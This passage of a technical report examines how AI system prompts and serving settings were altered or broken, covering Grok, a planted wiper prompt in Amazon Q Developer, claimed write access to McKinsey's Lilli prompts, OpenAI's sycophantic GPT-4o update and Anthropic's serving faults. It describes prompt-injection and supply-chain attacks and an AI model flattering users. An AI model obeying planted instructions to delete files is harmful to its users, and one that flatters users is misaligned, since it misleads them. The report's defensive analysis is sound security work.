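The old instructions were presumably still in the program because nobody deleted them when xAI stopped using them. The instructions that came back in July include the line about being "extremely skeptical" that was in the published prompt in May, so they seem related to an earlier prompt, though xAI has not confirmed this. As with the Google and Cloudflare outages, the fault was already in the code and a later change triggered it.

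To catch this, xAI would have needed to check the text just before it reached the model. A hash of the complete text would be useless because each request contains a different post, but the program can keep the fixed instructions separate and hash only those. If the hash was not on the approved list, the server could raise an alarm or refuse to answer. On 7 July, that alarm would have gone off with the first reply after 11 PM. xAI's statement mentions new "observability systems", which might include such a check, but gives no details.

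Getting a chatbot to repeat its instructions, as users did in February, has one advantage over reading them in the GitHub repository. It shows roughly what the model received, including anything other code added, though the copy may contain errors or inventions. The repository gives the exact wording of a file, but that file may not be all the model receives.

Willison described xAI's process for updating the repository as manual and "clearly not adequate for the job", and urged the company to automate updates so that they happen whenever a new prompt goes live. With a manual process, even an ordinary edit to the template becomes public only if somebody remembers to copy it to the repository.

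### What became of the promises

Of xAI's promises, the one to publish its prompts on GitHub is the easiest for outsiders to check. xAI listed the repository among its public ones in October 2025, and it was still available about a year after its creation, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*. It has templates for the chat assistant, the bot on X and some other features.

The public prompt repository proved useful a week after the July incident. xAI had found that its new model, Grok 4, searched the internet when a user asked for its surname and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. When asked for an opinion, the model sometimes searched for what Musk thought. By 15 July the company had changed the prompts and published the changes. Willison could point to the exact sentence that told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, and to a later edit that added three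 words to another line. Readers can follow changes in wording through the repository, but they can't see who approved them or confirm that the live bot is using them.

xAI has published nothing that would let anyone verify the promised check on employees. The natural place to look is the company's safety framework, which it has revised several times. xAI (2025) issued the first version after the July incident on 20 August, and neither that version nor the one that xAI (2025) dated 30 December contains a rule on who may edit a prompt. The version by xAI (2026), in force since 30 June 2026, has no such rule either, nor any commitment to log prompt edits or publish them.

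The 2026 framework lists system prompts, alongside training and filters, among the safeguards that enforce xAI's basic policy of refusing harmful requests. Deleting the relevant lines would weaken a safety measure, but a prompt edit is not among the listed triggers for a new evaluation. The triggers include an updated model and a serious incident, so a bad edit could lead to an evaluation after it had caused harm. The framework also mentions insider threats and role-based access. These controls could limit who can change a prompt, but xAI describes them mainly as protection for model weights and user data.

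The omission means that outsiders have only xAI's word for its May promise. xAI may still have an internal rule. The framework is mostly about catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, and a rule on code review might be in an unpublished engineering handbook.

There is similarly little evidence about the monitoring team. The 2026 framework lists real-time monitoring and alerts based on public comments on X, but includes no commitment to a team or to any hours. The August and December 2025 versions describe Grok's public replies as a form of transparency because anyone can comment on them. People discovered the May edit from those replies, but this approach relies on users for part of the detection.

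None of the later Grok controversies is publicly known to involve a prompt edit by staff. Some months after July, Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly, ranking him above Isaac Newton, and Musk blamed "adversarial prompting" by users for some of the replies. Grok's image tools, which users had exploited to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent, then drew international scrutiny. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* covers both episodes.

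In August 2026, users found that Grok would repeat the text of an X profile word for word if asked. They filled their profiles with false accusations against Musk and calls for his assassination, and Grok posted them. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* reports that X deleted the posts quickly but xAI issued no formal statement. The only explanation came from Grok, when users asked it.

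## A malicious prompt shipped in Amazon Q Developer, July 2025

xAI never explained how someone got around its review process in May 2025. Two months later, an outsider planted a prompt in a product of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. In this case outsiders could trace most of the route, because the product's source code is public and AWS issued bulletins about the incident.

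Amazon Q Developer is an AI assistant that writes and runs code for programmers. Version 1.84.0 of its extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code contained a prompt telling the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. AWS said a syntax error stopped the prompt from working. The extension had more than 964,000 installations, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). The assistant can run commands on a programmer's computer and use their cloud accounts, so planted instructions could do more damage there than in a chatbot that only writes text.

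### How the prompt got into the release

AWS keeps the extension's code in a public GitHub repository. Anyone can propose an edit by submitting a pull request, which someone with write access then accepts or rejects. AWS also used CodeBuild, its service for compiling and testing programs, to build pull requests automatically, so submitted code could run before anyone had read it.

The build machine also held an access token, a kind of password that CodeBuild uses to reach the repository. AWS (2025) explained that an attacker could submit a pull request whose code copied the machine's memory and extracted the token. The token gave write access to the repository. Read access alone would have been of little use, since the code was already public. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) called the token "inappropriately scoped".

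With the token, the attacker could add commits directly, so according to AWS, nobody at Amazon needed to accept the change. Some commentators wrote that Amazon had merged the attacker's pull request, which would mean that someone there had accepted it.

Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* gives times from GitHub's records and from GH Archive, an independent public record of activity on GitHub. The table combines these times with those on AWS's bulletins.

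| UTC | Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July, 20:10 | 13 July, 13:10 | The attacker puts the prompt into a backup file in the repository |
| 13 July, 20:30 | 13 July, 13:30 | The attacker edits the packaging script to fetch that file |
| 17 July, 20:29 | 17 July, 13:29 | AWS releases version 1.84.0 |
| 18 July, 23:21 | 18 July, 16:21 | AWS reverses the edit to the script |
| 19 July, 03:58 | 18 July, 20:58 | AWS releases version 1.85.0 |
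| 23 July, 14:02 | 23 July, 07:02 | 404 Media reports the incident |
| 24 July, 01:00 | 23 July, 18:00 | AWS publishes its first bulletin |
| 26 July, 01:00 | 25 July, 18:00 | AWS corrects that bulletin and explains the token theft in a second one |

Some press reports give other dates. A report reposted by CISO2CISO has version 1.84.0 released on 19 July and replaced two days later, but the GitHub times rule this out. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* dates the first bulletin to 19 July, but AWS's own page gives 23 July. By the GitHub times, version 1.84.0 was current for about 31 and a half hours.

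The date of the token theft is uncertain. The person who claimed responsibility told 404 Media that they had submitted a pull request at the end of June from "a random account with no existing access". mbgsec (2025), the blog that first published the timeline, reports no June activity in GH Archive for the repository by the account behind the July commits. The attacker may have used a different account. They could also have hidden the theft by replacing the malicious code with harmless code after the build had run, a method described in The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach*. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told The Stack that he still hadn't seen the commit that extracted the token.

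A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported the weakness in CodeBuild to AWS, and AWS discovered during its investigation that someone had already exploited it. AWS has not published the date of the report.

### What the prompt was meant to do

The prompt told the assistant to wipe the user's files and settings, then use any AWS credentials on the computer to delete cloud resources, and to continue until it had finished. Code in the extension was supposed to pass this prompt to Amazon Q's command-line program, with options that trusted every tool and gave the user no chance to refuse. The attacker had therefore planted tool permissions along with the prompt.

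GCVE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) reproduces Amazon's entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to the entry, the planted code ran when the extension started, but a syntax error (a mistake in the grammar of a programming language or command) prevented a successful call to the command-line program. The mistake was probably in the command that the code put together, since a mistake in the extension's own code would more likely have stopped the extension from building or starting. Amazon did not identify the mistake or say whether the assistant would have obeyed the prompt if the call had worked.

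The self-described attacker told 404 Media that they had broken the code on purpose. They said they wanted to expose Amazon's "AI" "security theater" and had built a defective wiper "as a warning", to see whether the company would admit to its poor security. Only the attacker's word supports this, and a deliberate fault would look the same in the code as a careless one. Their claim that they could have done much more damage is easier to believe, because someone able to write to the repository could have planted code that worked.

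AWS said the incident had not affected any customer resources. Corey Quinn, a commentator on AWS, objected that the prompt told the assistant to record its deletions in a file on the user's computer, where Amazon could not look. But AWS had based its conclusion on the code, and if the error blocked the call on every machine, there were no deletions to record. Anyone with a copy of 1.84.0 could examine the same code. In *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, 404 Media also judged the risk of wiped computers to be low.

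### A recorded change and an approved one

Version control recorded the attacker's edits accurately. Zenity Labs attributes both commits to the account lkmanka58. On the morning of 13 July, that account posted a complaint in the same repository, calling Amazon Q a "donkey" and urging people to boycott it. About twelve and a half hours later, the account changed the script that packages the product. The commit was in the public history for four days before AWS released it.

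The attacker partly disguised the commit by copying the message and author date from another developer's harmless commit, according to mbgsec. Git, the version control program that GitHub uses, lets whoever makes a commit set both. It protects them against later alteration but doesn't check that they are true.

The prompt was also missing from the main branch, which AWS builds releases from. The edited script fetched the backup file through a tag, a label for one version of a repository, and wrote it over one of the extension's source files. It did this only in production builds, so tests on other builds would not have included the prompt. As with the July change to Grok, someone comparing the usual files before and after the change would not have found the new instructions. But they would have seen a new download step in the packaging script, and a careful reviewer would have had good reason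 to ask why a release needed to overwrite its own source code with a backup.

Nobody had to review the malicious code, which AWS said "was automatically included in a release". AWS did not specify whether the repository had no rule requiring a second person's approval or had one that exempted the token. Matt Moore of Chainguard, a software security company, told The Stack that the attack might have been impossible with strong branch protections, which can prevent anyone from writing to the main branch without review.

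AWS could also have checked for approval at release. Some companies' systems block builds that contain unreviewed code, and such a check could have stopped version 1.84.0 even though the attacker had bypassed review in the repository.

Three people reviewed the edit that removed the malicious code, far more attention than the code got when it was added. Zenity Labs found having three reviewers unusual when it looked at neighbouring changes. AWS clearly had people who could review a change to the packaging script, but its process did not require them to review, before the release, the change that added the malicious code.

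### What the release hash proves

In its bulletin, AWS published the SHA-256 hash of version 1.84.0, a 64-character string that anyone can recompute from their own copy of the file. If the two strings match, the copy is identical to the release AWS identified as bad. A company can search its computers for files with that hash and remove them, even if someone has renamed them. The search will miss altered copies, including forks (modified versions that other people maintain), which AWS also told customers to update.

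A matching hash doesn't show that anyone approved the file's contents. AWS's own build process produced the file with the malicious code already in it, so the hash covers that code too. AWS has also supplied hashes with its ordinary releases. SourceForge's *Amazon Q for VS Code 1.86.0* (2025), a mirror of the version from 30 July, has a hash file beside the package. If AWS provided one for 1.84.0 too, a customer who checked the download on 17 July would have got a match and installed the planted prompt. The check only detects changes made after release, and the attacker had made this one before then.

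The hash also can't show that the file came only from the source code on the main branch. A customer who rebuilt the extension from that source and compared the result with AWS's file might still have missed the prompt, because a production build would have run the same script and fetched the same backup file.

Evidence of approval would have to be a separate record. For example, AWS could publish a signed list of the commits in each release and who reviewed each one. With such a list, the attacker's edit to the packaging script would have appeared without a reviewer, or with the name of someone who could deny reviewing it.

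### What AWS disclosed and changed

AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the malicious code and withdrew version 1.84.0. On 18 July it changed its guidelines for managing contributions to the extension, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant*.

AWS did all this quietly at first. The changelog for 1.85.0 listed only "Miscellaneous non-user-facing changes", and AWS published its first bulletin 11 hours after 404 Media's story. It may have had a good reason to wait, since the CodeBuild weakness also exposed its customers' repositories and an early announcement could have alerted other attackers. But people who still had 1.84.0 got no official warning for almost five days after the fix.

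In its first bulletin, AWS also wrongly described the unapproved modification as "attempted" and said that the issue had not affected any end users. Two days later, the company acknowledged that it had distributed the malicious code with the extension.

AWS added protections to CodeBuild against copying a build machine's memory, but warned that these were not enough because code from a pull request can access anything the build environment can. It advised customers not to build strangers' pull requests automatically and to remove write permission from tokens that don't need it.

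On 7 August, AWS added an approval gate to CodeBuild. AWS's *Pull request comment approval* explains that customers can require a team member to review an outsider's code before the build runs. The documentation does not link this feature to the Amazon Q incident, but the feature addresses the first step of the attack.

The incident led researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, to examine CodeBuild settings in other public repositories, according to Techzine's *CodeBreach enables takeover of AWS GitHub repositories*. They found a similar weakness in four AWS projects. The projects were meant to build pull requests only from trusted accounts, identified by number, but their filters did not require an exact match. If the trusted number were 12345, for instance, an account numbered 9912345 would also pass. One of the projects was the AWS software development kit for JavaScript, which Wiz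 estimates is installed in about two-thirds of cloud environments, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

In July, AWS had recommended that customers use a filter for trusted accounts, among other protections. Wiz reported the flaw in August 2025, and AWS disclosed it the following January in *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026). AWS said that it had fixed the filters within 48 hours, replaced credentials and audited its other public repositories, and that nobody except the researchers had exploited the flaw.

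These measures make it harder to steal a token. None of the three bulletins mentions a rule that a second person must approve every commit before it goes into a release, so it is unclear whether someone who obtained a token could still ship a change alone.

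## Prompts stored in a writable database: McKinsey's Lilli, 2026

In March 2026 the security start-up CodeWall reported that it had gained the access needed to edit the prompts of Lilli, an AI assistant that staff at the consulting firm McKinsey use to search the firm's documents and prepare work for clients. Neither CodeWall nor McKinsey has reported that anyone altered a prompt. Lilli's prompts were stored in a live database, where an edit needs no release and makes no commit. The attacker who planted a prompt in Amazon Q, by contrast, needed a release from AWS to deliver it, and outsiders could later trace it through the public commit history.

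### What CodeWall reported and what McKinsey confirmed

CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* dates the intrusion to 28 February 2026. By this account, an AI agent with no password got in through a flaw in one of Lilli's API endpoints. Within two hours it could read and write the whole production database, which held 46.5 million chat messages and Lilli's system prompts. CodeWall warned that an intruder could have rewritten the prompts with a single command, for example to skew financial advice or remove the rules on what Lilli should refuse.

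The agent also found 95 prompt and model configurations, covering 12 types of model. Later accounts, including Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, reported these as 95 writable system prompts, which CodeWall did not claim. CodeWall counted prompts and model settings together and listed them among the things the agent found beyond the database. It said separately that the prompts were in the database the agent could write to. So nobody outside the two companies knows how many prompts an intruder could have rewritten, though rewriting one widely used prompt would be enough to do harm.

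CodeWall told McKinsey on 1 March and published its post on 9 March. In a statement dated 11 March, McKinsey (2026) confirmed a vulnerability in Lilli and said it had fixed the problem within hours. It also said that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no sign that the researcher, or anyone else without permission, had seen clients' data or confidential information. The statement doesn't mention prompts, and an investigation into who read client data might not show whether anyone had changed an instruction.

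In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, the security analyst Edward Kiledjian considered the flaw credible but the claimed scope unproven. CodeWall published no screenshots or commands, and no evidence of what the agent's database account could change. The large totals might be records the agent read or row counts it inferred. He added that CodeWall did not clearly separate the data the agent could reach from the data it took, so CodeWall's account and McKinsey's could both be true. FStech's *McKinsey working to fix flaws in AI system after hack* likewise mentions the names of hundreds of thousands of documents, not their contents.

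The evidence for write access to the prompts is even weaker, because CodeWall described no test write, such as adding a harmless row and deleting it. A Hacker News commenter who identified himself as CodeWall's founder acknowledged that a language model had written most of the post's factual content from the agent's findings. However, the founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post before publication. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the claim about prompts, but Price is the only source for that review.

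CodeWall sells automated security testing, and its post ends with an appeal to potential customers. In October 2026 CodeWall (2026) cited its access to Lilli's database in a press release announcing $4 million in funding. It had a commercial reason to describe the danger broadly, while McKinsey, which advises clients on using AI, had one to describe it narrowly.

### Why teams keep prompts in a database

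Staff can correct a prompt stored in a database within seconds, without a programmer's help. If a bank's chatbot gives customers the wrong opening hours, a product manager can type the right ones into a web form, and the next conversation will use them.

A database also suits products with many prompts. CodeWall counted 384,000 AI assistants on Lilli. If staff created them with their own instructions, as users of similar products do, it would be impractical for McKinsey to put each one through a software release.

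When the product manager presses "save", the form typically runs a command like this one:

`UPDATE prompts SET text = 'new wording' WHERE name = 'refunds';`

The command replaces the old wording, which may then survive only in last night's backup. If the new wording leads the chatbot to promise refunds that the bank doesn't owe, engineers can't restore that backup over the live database, because they would lose the day's conversations. They have to load the backup somewhere else and copy one row back. When a customer complains weeks later about something the chatbot wrote, the bank may be unable to tell which version of the prompt was in use.

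The command requires neither a second person's approval nor a test. McKinsey's *Building Lilli at the speed of change* describes testing new capabilities on early groups of users before releasing them to the whole firm. An edit to a shared row would skip those groups and reach everyone at once. McKinsey hasn't published how its staff edit Lilli's prompts, and they may well follow a careful procedure. But if CodeWall is right about the write access, the database did not enforce that procedure.

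Any program that can write to the table can also change the prompt without using the web form, and many applications use one powerful database account for everything. CodeWall later tested McKinsey's two main rivals, Boston Consulting Group and Bain. Its *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* reports an account with full write privileges behind a tool that was open to the internet. Its *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* reports a single account that could read and write 11 databases.

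Researchers at another security company, Security Research Labs, found a similar weakness without touching a database directly. *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, by Rehme, Piontek and Marx, describes how an error page on a large organisation's AI assistant revealed the administrator's password. With that password, the researchers could open the ordinary administrator's panel and change the assistant's personas, model parameters and behaviour settings.

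### Whether an edited prompt leaves a trace

CodeWall wrote that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail", but Kiledjian called this claim "too absolute" because detection depends on which records the owner keeps. The attack CodeWall described would be a web request carrying a database command, and most systems record the request, the command or both. Some common alarms would still not go off. A program that watches a server's files for changes would detect none, because the prompt is not in a file of its own, and the server would run as usual.

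| Record | What it holds after a prompt edit | Who can switch it off or alter it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction log | The change itself, in a format meant for the database | Database administrators | Minutes to weeks, unless someone archives it |
| Audit table | Old and new wording, time and database account | The owners of the prompt table and the audit table, and administrators | Until someone deletes the rows |
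| Statement log | The text of the command, often with time and account | Administrators | Usually days or weeks |
| Backups | The wording at the time of each backup | Whoever controls the backup storage | Often about a month |
| Web server log | The time and sender of the request, rarely its contents | Server administrators | Days to months |

A database writes each change to a transaction log before it updates the main files, so that it can recover after a crash. Most databases do this without any special set-up, so CodeWall's claim is literally false for them at the moment of the edit. But the record can be lost quickly. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, reuses the log's space once it no longer needs the entries for recovery. MySQL, another widely used database, deletes its log of changes after 30 days by default, and an administrator can switch that log off for a single session. If an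 intruder had changed one of Lilli's prompts in October 2025 and restored it a week later, a 30-day log would have held no record of either edit by the time CodeWall wrote to McKinsey.

An audit table is much easier to use, but someone has to create it. The usual method is a trigger, a small program that the database runs whenever a row changes. The trigger copies the old wording, the new wording, the time and the account into the audit table. If the bank's chat program connects with an account that owns all the tables, an intruder who hijacks that connection can disable the trigger, rewrite the prompt and switch the trigger back on. The intruder's edit stays on record if a different account owns both the prompt table and the audit table, and the chat program's account has no rights over the trigger or the audit entries. A database administrator could still alter the audit table undetected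 unless the bank also makes it tamper-evident.

Keeping a record in the same place as the thing it describes is risky. According to CodeWall, Bain's platform stored its activity log in the database, and the log contained 36,869 login tokens. Each was valid for a year, so most were probably useful to an intruder. Copying each entry to a separate system with separate administrators would remove an intruder's easiest way to erase the evidence.

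Even a complete audit table may not identify the editor. If every staff edit and every chat goes through one database account, malicious and routine changes are recorded under the same name. To distinguish them, the program has to pass the signed-in person's identity to the database. A command that an intruder inserts into a request will have no identity attached or a false one. A prompt edit with no identity attached is then a good reason for an alert. Prompts are edited far less often than chat messages are sent, so the bank could realistically have someone check every such alert.

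None of this shows what Lilli's logs contained. CodeWall's agent might have been able to see whether the database had an audit table, but not the logs that McKinsey or its suppliers kept elsewhere. McKinsey's investigators presumably had some records, since they reached a conclusion about access. The statement does not specify which records they used or whether these went back to July 2023, when Lilli came into use.

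### A safer arrangement that keeps quick edits

The bank can keep both the web form and the prompt database, but change who may write to the prompts and what the chat server does before it uses one.

First, the chat program's account gets permission only to read the prompt tables. It still needs to write customers' messages, but databases allow different permissions for each table. This step alone would block the attack that CodeWall described, because a command slipped into a request runs with the chat program's rights. A separate prompt service, with its own account and a login for staff, does all the writing. An edit then goes through these steps:

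1. The product manager types the new wording into the form. The prompt service computes its hash and stores the text as a new row under that hash, leaving older versions untouched.
2. The service runs the bank's tests and shows a second person the old and new wording side by side.
3. When that person approves, the service signs a short record with the prompt's name, its hash and a release number. The signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check, and the key stays outside the database.
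4. The service makes the new version live, at first for a small share of conversations.
5. Before using a prompt, the chat server recomputes the hash of the text and checks it against the signed record. If they don't match, it refuses the text, keeps the last approved version and raises an alarm.

The signature matters because an intruder may gain access to more than the chat program's account. If they used an administrator's password to change the wording of a prompt, the hash would no longer match. But they could instead store the malicious text as a new version with a correct hash, and add that hash to the list of approved ones if the list were unsigned and in the same database. When the record has to be signed, they can't approve the new version, because they don't have the key.

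The name and release number in the record prevent two smaller attacks. Without the name, an intruder could give the customer chatbot a prompt that the bank had approved for its internal fraud team. The release number stops an intruder from bringing back last year's refund policy, which still has a valid approval, provided that each chat server stores the highest number it has received and refuses anything lower. To restore an earlier prompt, the bank approves the old text again under a new number, which takes seconds because the text is still in the table.

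This keeps most of the speed. The product manager still needs no programmer, and a server can hash even a very long prompt in about a millisecond or less. The delay comes from the tests and from waiting for a colleague. In an emergency, the bank could let one person on duty release a change alone, with the servers returning to the previous version after an hour unless someone else has approved the new one. The bank could require a second person's approval only for shared prompts, since it would be excessive for a personal assistant that only its creator uses.

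The approval protects the prompts only if an intruder cannot create or control the approvers' accounts. In the case that Rehme and colleagues describe, anyone with the stolen administrator's password could also create and modify users. If that panel had required a second person's approval, they could have created a second account and approved the change themselves. The bank therefore needs to manage its approvers somewhere that the prompt service's administrators cannot change on their own. An intruder who controls the chat server could still remove the check, and the check would not cover text that code adds afterward, as happened with Grok in July 2025.

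A check on prompts also doesn't protect everything else that shapes an answer. Michael D'Angelo, a co-founder of Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, argues in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that routing rules and retrieval settings need the same care when they are stored as editable rows. The bank could sign those too. Signing documents would be much harder, because no second person could read all 3.68 million passages of text that CodeWall counted as available to Lilli for its answers. An intruder who could write to that store might change a figure in one passage without touching any prompt.

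## Approved changes that made answers worse: OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026

The bank's signed records would prove that a second person had approved a prompt, but not that the prompt was good. OpenAI in April 2025, and Anthropic in the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, released changes that had passed their usual reviews and tests but gave users worse answers for days or weeks. Both companies later published detailed accounts of how this happened.

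### OpenAI's flattering update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

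The update changed the model's weights rather than its serving configuration, but it went through the same kind of approval, and OpenAI's first fix was to edit the system prompt.

OpenAI trains these updates with reward signals, which are scores that make some kinds of answers more likely and others less likely. The April update combined several changes, including a new signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

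Before the release, OpenAI ran the update through test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

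OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, and some of them thought that this one "felt" slightly off. The numbers looked good, however, and OpenAI released the update because users had reacted positively. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up data and also counts thumbs-up responses in its A/B tests. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would score well. Like CrowdStrike's validator, the test had the same error as the thing it was checking. The staff testers were the only independent check, and their opinion could not block the release.

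Testers probably find something odd about many of the new models they try, and OpenAI did not disclose how often they had raised similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. This makes it hard to judge whether OpenAI should have acted on their doubts at the time.

OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. It is also adding sycophancy tests to the release process and may let volunteers try some updates early. It did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it now intends to announce subtle changes too.

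### The emergency prompt edit

By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous model on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. For much of that time, the prompt edit was the only protection for users who still had the flattering model. OpenAI wrote that the edit was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly, but published no measurements of its effect.

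Willison (2025) compared the old and new prompts, which a user known for extracting such texts had captured. The old prompt instructed the model to match the user's "vibe", and the new one instructed it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the line about the vibe did not cause the problem and that the edit was a temporary workaround. Many people reading only the prompt's edit history would have wrongly blamed that line. An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, had also blamed the original system message, writing that it had "unintended behavior effects".

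OpenAI did not say who approved the emergency edit or what tests it passed. A second reader and a short test would probably have caused little delay. The flattering model had been reaching users for about three days, so an extra hour of checks would have prolonged the problem by 1% to 2%. But when an alarm detects an outage within minutes, an hour of review could account for most of the damage. Speed matters less for faults in an answer's tone or judgement, because people usually take much longer to notice them.

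A company can still need to make an edit before anyone is available to review it. Suppose the bank's chatbot starts promising compensation at 2 AM on a Sunday. An emergency path could work like this:

1. The engineer on duty records what is wrong, and the prompt service lets them change that one prompt for the next few hours.
2. The engineer first tries the last approved version. This needs no new judgement about wording, and it fixes the problem if a recent prompt edit caused it.
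3. If that fails, as it would have at OpenAI, where the fault was in the weights, the engineer writes new text. The service runs a few minutes of tests, including the questions that exposed the fault.
4. The service releases the text, marks it in the log as unreviewed and sends the old and new wording to the rest of the team.
5. By a fixed deadline, someone else approves the edit, rewrites it or removes it.

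If nobody reviews the edit in time, the system could restore the old prompt automatically, which limits the harm a careless or malicious engineer can do. In OpenAI's case, though, that would have brought the flattery back in the middle of the rollback. Leaving the edit in place and calling a second person avoids this problem, but a malicious edit then stays live until somebody answers. The bank could choose by type of edit, automatically reversing unreviewed edits that loosen a limit, such as by raising the refund cap, and calling a second person about those that tighten one.

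The reviewer should also recheck the fix once the underlying fault is gone. An instruction written to restrain a flattering model may make the restored model curt, and it may stay in the prompt for months because nobody remembers why it is there. Counting how often people use the emergency path is also useful. If they use it every week, the normal path is probably too slow, and they may have started using the emergency path for changes that could wait, as Cloudflare's engineers did with their global configuration system.

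### Three serving faults at Anthropic, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that year in the software and settings that run its models, with no change to the weights.

| Fault | Start | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 4 September, reaching all platforms by 18 September |
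| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | 2 September |
| Fault in word selection | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The first fault was that Anthropic's router sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for a coming feature, which would let Sonnet 4 handle very long conversations. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread the load between servers greatly increased the number of misrouted requests, and the worst hour came on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected much more than others, because the router tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server as the first.

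The second fault was a misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and programmers sometimes got code with obvious mistakes.

The third fault was a bug in the fast, approximate method that Anthropic's TPU program used to find the highest-scored words before picking one. For some models and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), the method returned completely wrong results. A workaround had been hiding the bug. Engineers added it in December 2024, after Anthropic found that the program sometimes lost the top-scored word when the temperature was 0. They later traced that loss to rounding, because some steps stored the scores with 16 bits and others with 32, so two steps could rank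 different words first. In late August 2025, Anthropic released code that fixed the rounding but exposed the bug by removing the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary.

In the earlier refund example, if the program loses "Monday", the top-scored word, a customer at a temperature of 1.0 reads "Tuesday" about 73% of the time and "Friday" about 27%. At 0.2, which the bank chose for consistency, the customer reads "Tuesday" more than 99% of the time. Nearly every customer would get the wrong day even with the bank's approved temperature in force.

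Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and partly because the tests were too noisy. If a request sent to the wrong server were 20 percentage points more likely to get a bad answer, and 0.8% of requests were affected, the overall success rate would fall by 0.16 points. On a test of 1,000 questions that the model gets right 80% of the time, chance alone typically moves the score by more than a point. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were affected, the score would fall by 3.2 points, which such a test might just detect.

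The three faults also produced different symptoms on different models and platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic's privacy rules restrict engineers from reading conversations that users have not reported as feedback, which made it harder to find examples. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change because the change was routine. A timeline showing every change to the serving configuration alongside the number of complaints might have suggested the link sooner. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no clear way to connect the reports to each of its recent changes.

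Anthropic has replaced the approximate method with an exact one and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. It also promised more sensitive tests, run continuously on the systems customers use. A test on a separate machine could not have found the first fault, because its requests would not have passed through the faulty router. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on its status page, marks the incident as resolved on 17 September, a day before the date Anthropic gives for completing the routing fix on Amazon's platform.

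### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

About six months later, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the problem to three changes in the product and found that the service it sells to other developers was unaffected. If the tests added the previous autumn covered the servers and not the application, they might have worked as intended and still missed the faults.

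On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model works on a problem before answering, from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster, and a message in the program explained the change. The tests were accurate, but Anthropic had misjudged what its customers wanted. Users could switch back, and Anthropic added several reminders of this, but most kept the new default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

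The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model the whole conversation with each message, including the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic keeps a processed copy of that text, called a cache, which makes the next message cheaper and faster. After an hour without a message, the copy is gone and the servers have to process everything again. Anthropic decided to delete the old reasoning at that point to save time and cost. The program was supposed to delete it once, when the user came back, but repeated the deletion on every later turn of the session. The model went on editing files without a record of why it had made its earlier edits. The deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their usage limits early.

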